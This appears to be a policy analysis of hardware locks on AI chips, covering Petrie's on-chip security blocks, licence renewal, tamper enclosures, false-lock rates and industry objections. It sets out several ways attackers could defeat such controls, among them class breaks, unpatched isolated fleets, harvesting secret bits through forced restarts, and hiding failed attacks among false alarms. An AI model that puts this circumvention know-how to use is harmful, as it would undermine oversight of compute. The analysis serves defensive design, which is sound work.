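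A regulator that issues licences can apply more pressure by refusing to renew the licence of any chip whose signed reports show old firmware. If licences lasted 7.7 days, a compliant owner would have to update their chips within about a week, or later if they had a stock of unused licences. This doesn't work against an attacker who has already used a flaw to get past the licence check, because their chips no longer need licences.

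An isolated fleet doesn't receive patches, so its chips can keep running flawed firmware, and they will still accept a stolen key after the manufacturer revokes it. An owner could buy governed chips, leave them switched off with their original firmware, and wait for someone to find a flaw. If there were a 20 percent chance of that each year, the owner would have about an even chance of unlocking the fleet within three years. The chips would be worth less by then but could still run models.

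The defender may not know that a patch is needed. NiceHash publicised its unlocks because it wanted miners as customers, and news of the trial driver spread within days. A state that found a flaw in governed chips would have strong reason to keep it secret and use it on one large fleet. Inspectors might notice chips working without licences, but only at sites they can reach.

Patching does limit such a fleet, because newly made chips come with the flaw fixed and the owner can't use them to expand the fleet or replace broken chips. Without repairs or replacements, a fleet of 10,000 would shrink to between 5,400 and 7,800 in a year if hardware failed at the 2 to 5 percent a month that IBM has experienced. Repair workshops and a reserve of unpatched chips would slow the decline but not stop it. If the class break stays secret, however, the attacker can keep buying vulnerable chips.

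## What large-scale operation demands of the defender

A defender can make a class break harder to find by building the licence check into the chip's circuits instead of its firmware. Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of these checks into each chip. Of the proposals for governed chips, it relies most on the attacker's need for working hardware, because someone who defeats most of the checks may still have a chip that can't compute reliably. But lawful owners also need their chips to run at full speed for weeks, and the same checks can prevent that.

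### How a security block works

Each security block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonces from all the blocks to the regulator, who signs a licence for each nonce. A block accepts only a licence that matches its current nonce, so an owner can't reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip. When it accepts a licence, the block adds to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

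Each block does a small part of the chip's normal work, so the chip won't work properly if an attacker removes a block without replacing that block's function. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks might do addition.

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The nonces are 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches an earlier one at about 1 in $10^{25}$, even after a million chips have renewed their licences twice a day for five years.

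Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors looks tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from a chip's timing, power use or radio emissions. By Petrie's own figures, the signature checker leaves only 4,000 transistors for everything else. Storing the nonce would take about 2,600 of those, at roughly 20 transistors a bit, and Petrie also wants spare copies of the usage counter.

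The objection probably affects the number of blocks more than whether anyone can build them. If each block were five times larger, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5 percent of an H100, and 1,000 would take up 0.25 percent. Side-channel protection also matters less in Petrie's main design than in variants that store secret keys, because its blocks contain only a public key.

### Whether the attacker's advantage is reversed

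Defenders of computer systems usually have the harder task, since they must close every hole and an attacker needs only one. Petrie argues that scattered security blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. Later in the paper, however, Petrie writes that an attacker would need to disable most of the blocks.

Unlocking every block is much harder than unlocking most of them. Suppose an attacker succeeds on each of 1,000 blocks 60 percent of the time, and a failure leaves that block locked but does no other harm. The chance of unlocking all 1,000 is about 1 in $10^{222}$, while the chance of unlocking more than half is almost 100 percent.

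How many blocks an attacker must unlock depends on what the blocks control. Suppose a chip has 128 cores with eight blocks in each, and a core works only if all eight are unlocked. An attacker who unlocked 99 percent of the blocks would get about 92 percent of the cores working, and software could avoid the rest. If the blocks instead controlled routes that all the cores share, a single locked block could make the whole chip useless. Putting blocks on the shared routes therefore gives stronger protection, but a single faulty block could then disable a lawful owner's chip.

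Petrie's reversal also assumes that the attacker must defeat each block separately. That is true of edits to the silicon and of glitches aimed at one block at a time, but not of design mistakes, which identical blocks share. If a malformed licence caused one block to increase its allowance, the same attack would work on every block of every chip of that type, so adding blocks would not make it harder.

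Petrie proposes building several different designs into each chip. Some blocks could use other signature methods, including ones that resist quantum computers. Others could avoid random numbers by combining a block's identity with a permanent count of the licences it has used. Counting daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses per block.

Mixing designs helps against attackers, but it also raises the chance that at least one design locks out lawful owners. For illustration, the table assumes that each design has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that attackers can exploit and a 2 percent chance of containing one that locks out lawful owners, and that these chances are independent.

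| Arrangement | Chance that attackers can unlock the chip | Chance that a flaw locks out lawful owners |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 10% | 2% |
| Three designs, and the chip needs all three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Three designs, and the chip needs any two | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The last arrangement improves on a single design in both respects, but the chip would need duplicate circuits so that it could run with one group of blocks locked. The designs might also share a weakness. Blocks that count licences in antifuses need a high voltage to record each one, and Petrie suggests that several blocks could share the circuit that supplies this voltage. An attacker who disabled that circuit might be able to reuse old licences on all of those blocks.

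Finally, an attacker might find work the chip can do without using any security block. Petrie would prevent this by auditing the chip's layout to check that every route for data and computation passes through several blocks.

### False locks across a large fleet

Suppose each chip wrongly locks itself once every ten years on average. Someone who owned one chip would hardly notice, but a fleet of 100,000 would have about 27 false locks a day. If all the chips were training one model, these locks would add about a third to the roughly 80 failures a day that Meta expects at that scale.

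If a chip needs all 10,000 of its blocks to work, limiting it to one false lock every ten years means limiting each block to an average of one every 100,000 years. Ordinary wear would probably cause few false locks, because the blocks would contain only 0.5 percent of the chip's transistors and would add very little to its failures if they wore out at the same rate as the rest. More likely causes are licences that arrive late or corrupted, design mistakes that appear only in rare conditions, and attack sensors that are triggered by normal operation.

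The damage from a false lock depends on how the chip responds. The mildest response is to reset the usage allowance, so that the owner needs a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes harsher ones. The chip could erase the key it needs to start, as some commercial security modules do, or delete the settings that make its external connections work. It could also release acid onto the silicon or use a material that expands with heat and shatters the chip.

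The table compares three responses for a fleet of 100,000 chips with 27 false alarms a day. It assumes a new licence takes ten minutes, restoring a key at an authorised workshop takes two weeks, and a chip costs $30,000.

| Response | Loss to a lawful owner | Loss to a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the allowance | Less than one chip out of service on average | Little, because the attacker can try again |
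| Erase the start-up key | About 380 chips out of service at any time | The chip, unless the workshop restores it |
| Destroy the chip | About 10,000 chips a year, worth $300 million | The chip |

Erasing the key looks like the best compromise. A lawful owner can send the chip back to a workshop to have the key restored, while a smuggler who tries this risks being caught. But a company cheating in secret could claim a false alarm, so the workshop would have to inspect every returned chip for signs of tampering. Its ability to restore keys would also make the workshop a target for theft and bribery.

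A high rate of false alarms would help a company hide its experiments with attacks. If a fleet of 100,000 chips had 10,000 false alarms a year, 500 more alarms from failed attacks would increase the total by only 5 percent. The regulator would need a way to tell false alarms from those caused by attacks.

The most damaging false locks would affect every chip at once. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed all copies of the regulator's signing key, the chips would be permanently disabled, and therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Backups make the key harder to destroy but give thieves more copies to try to steal.

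### Restarts and the licence service

Each security block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so honest owners lose any unused allowance, as they do under Petrie's 2024 firmware design. They also can't keep spare licences ready for a restart, because each licence must match a nonce that the block generates after it starts. This prevents smugglers from stockpiling licences, but it also prevents any chip from restarting without the regulator's help.

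A running chip can renew its licence early, so a short interruption in the licence service need not stop it. A chip that restarts during the interruption has to wait for the service to return. If the Llama 3 cluster had used such chips, and each GPU fault had forced one server to restart, the cluster would have lost about five of its 2,000 servers for each day that the service was down, which would be tolerable. If the whole site had to restart after a power cut while the service was down, however, every chip would have to wait.

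At Petrie's assumed two licences a day, the regulator's service would have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the rate would be 230,000 a second. The signing key would be in constant use, which would make it harder to protect than a key kept in a safe and used once a month. If several regulators had to sign each licence, each would need a service of this size.

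Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that if a network failed there would be time to send nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices. Longer licences also let stolen chips run longer. An isolated data center would always depend on couriers, including for every server that restarted after a repair.

Owners of isolated clusters may also object to the data that leaves the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the exact figure is 16 kilobytes, or 256 megabytes for 16,000 chips. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so the owner can't easily check that the nonces contain no secrets. Even if every bit were stolen data, daily renewals would take about seven years to leak a 671-gigabyte copy of DeepSeek-V3. With 10,000 blocks per chip, they would take less than nine months, and smaller secrets could leak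 in a day.

Frequent restarts would also weaken one of Petrie's backup designs, which uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows. The block selects 50 of them at random, and a valid licence must contain their values. The owner can record the values from each licence. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

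If the chip restarted every week, it would use about 260 licences in five years and reveal about 73 percent of the bits. An attacker would on average have fewer than 14 bits left to guess, and could try every combination in under four hours. An owner who planned to cheat could restart the chips on purpose while the regulator was still issuing licences. The regulator could limit licence requests, but this would also penalise honest owners with unreliable hardware.

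### Enclosures, cooling and repair

Petrie lists secure enclosures as an extra protection for security blocks. Petrie and Aarne's design, which uses a separate processor to check how the chip is used, depends on one. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attack and acts on it. Its sensors might measure the electrical properties of a mesh around the chip, which change when someone drills through the mesh. Another method is to send radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detect changes in how they reflect.

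The sensors need power even when the chip is switched off, including in transit. If their battery ran out in a warehouse, the chip would be left unprotected, or disabled if it treated a loss of power as an attack. A chip can avoid the need for a battery by deriving its secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes these variations, so the chip can no longer recreate the key.

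Such enclosures exist for much smaller devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. All four came from IBM or Private Machines, and no one had publicly broken either company's current products. But most research on tamper resistance concerns low-power devices such as smartcards, and researchers haven't tested the methods extensively on AI chips.

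Heat is the main obstacle to enclosing a chip. A 700-watt chip has to shed nearly all its heat through the enclosure. If the enclosure added just 0.02 °C per watt of thermal resistance, the chip would run 14 °C hotter and might have to slow down to avoid damage. The lawful owner would then face the same loss of performance that is supposed to deter attackers operating at scale.

Enclosures also get in the way of repairs. If 2 to 5 percent of accelerators failed each month, the range IBM has reported for hardware, technicians would need to open an enclosure around a 72-accelerator rack every 8 to 21 days. They would need an authorised way to switch off the tamper response, a method attackers would also want. An enclosure around a single chip would need opening far less often, but it would probably take longer to design.

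Operators could instead leave failed chips in place and work around them. At those failure rates, they would lose between a fifth and nearly half of the chips in a year. Many failures do not need hands-on work, so the real loss would be smaller, but still far larger than the cost of the security circuits.

Another defence in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* would make a chip's components authenticate one another and stop working if they detect unfamiliar parts. This would hinder workshops that rebuild cards from salvaged components. It would also stop a lawful technician from swapping in a spare part until someone had authorised it.

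A tamper-evident enclosure, which only records that someone has opened it, avoids many of these problems. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and a false alarm leads to an inspection but doesn't disable the chip. But it offers little protection for chips that inspectors can't reach.

### Speed, cost and the industry's objections

Security blocks would probably slow a chip only slightly, because they take up little space and Petrie would put them where signals have time to spare between clock ticks. But nobody has published measurements from a working version. The slowdown from Petrie and Aarne's enclosed processor is even less certain. Ansari points out that all data entering and leaving the chip would pass through this processor, and that no published work has examined how much this would slow the chip.

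Even a small slowdown matters to the defender because it affects every lawful owner. A 1 percent slowdown would add only about 13 hours to a 54-day training run, but across a million governed chips it would waste the computing power of 10,000 chips, the size of the cluster that Petrie wants to prevent. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guess, that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent if there were high-level support.

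American industry groups have objected to chip security rules on similar grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposed the Chip Security Act and warned against rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required mechanisms would add components, power use and processing, and that even slightly slower chips would delay frontier models. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Indian technology magazine DQIndia, argues that the act would raise questions about the reliability of American AI technology.

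These objections were written to oppose the act, but they are stronger against locks. An owner could comply with the act through software or audits, without new circuits. A chip with thousands of security blocks would need extra components, and a mistake in them could shut the chip down. If Representative Foster introduces his planned bill to require licences, the industry will have a much better case on reliability than it has against the act.

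The commercial risk could also make the locks less effective. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that buyers might turn to other suppliers, including Chinese firms. Customers worried about false locks could do the same, and the regulator would have no control over the chips they bought instead.

### Mistakes in silicon and the time to replace chips

Nobody can patch a security block after it is made. A design flaw that lets attackers in stays in every chip of that type. If a flaw locks out lawful owners, the manufacturer may have to replace the chips. A master code that unlocked faulty blocks would restore those owners' access, but anyone who stole it would have a class break.

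Petrie expects chipmakers to avoid such flaws with the methods they already use to check other circuits. Those methods are good at finding accidental faults, but security blocks must also withstand attackers who search for inputs the designers never tested. Factories need to test the blocks too, and any test mode that bypassed the licence check would be an obvious target.

Designers could correct a mistake when they make the next generation of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats this as an advantage, because attackers would regularly have to start again if accelerators last about three years. The benefit depends on owners retiring old chips on schedule. Chinese demand for old A100 servers in 2026 suggests that flawed chips could remain valuable for much longer than that.

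Slow replacement of older chips also delays any effect from the first locked chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones went on sale. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, governed chips would displace the others between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. The longer estimate Ansari cites, which allows four years for deployment, puts this between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

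Even these dates assume that the world's AI computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, older chips would make up a larger share of the total for longer. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Unless a chipmaker has been developing such hardware in secret, most of those data centers will open with chips that have no lock built into the silicon.

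Petrie and Aarne also consider adding hardware to existing accelerators, for example by replacing the part that connects each one to the network. This would be ready much sooner than hardware built into the chip, but an attacker could separate it from the accelerator more easily. A firmware lock could be ready sooner still, but it would be weaker.
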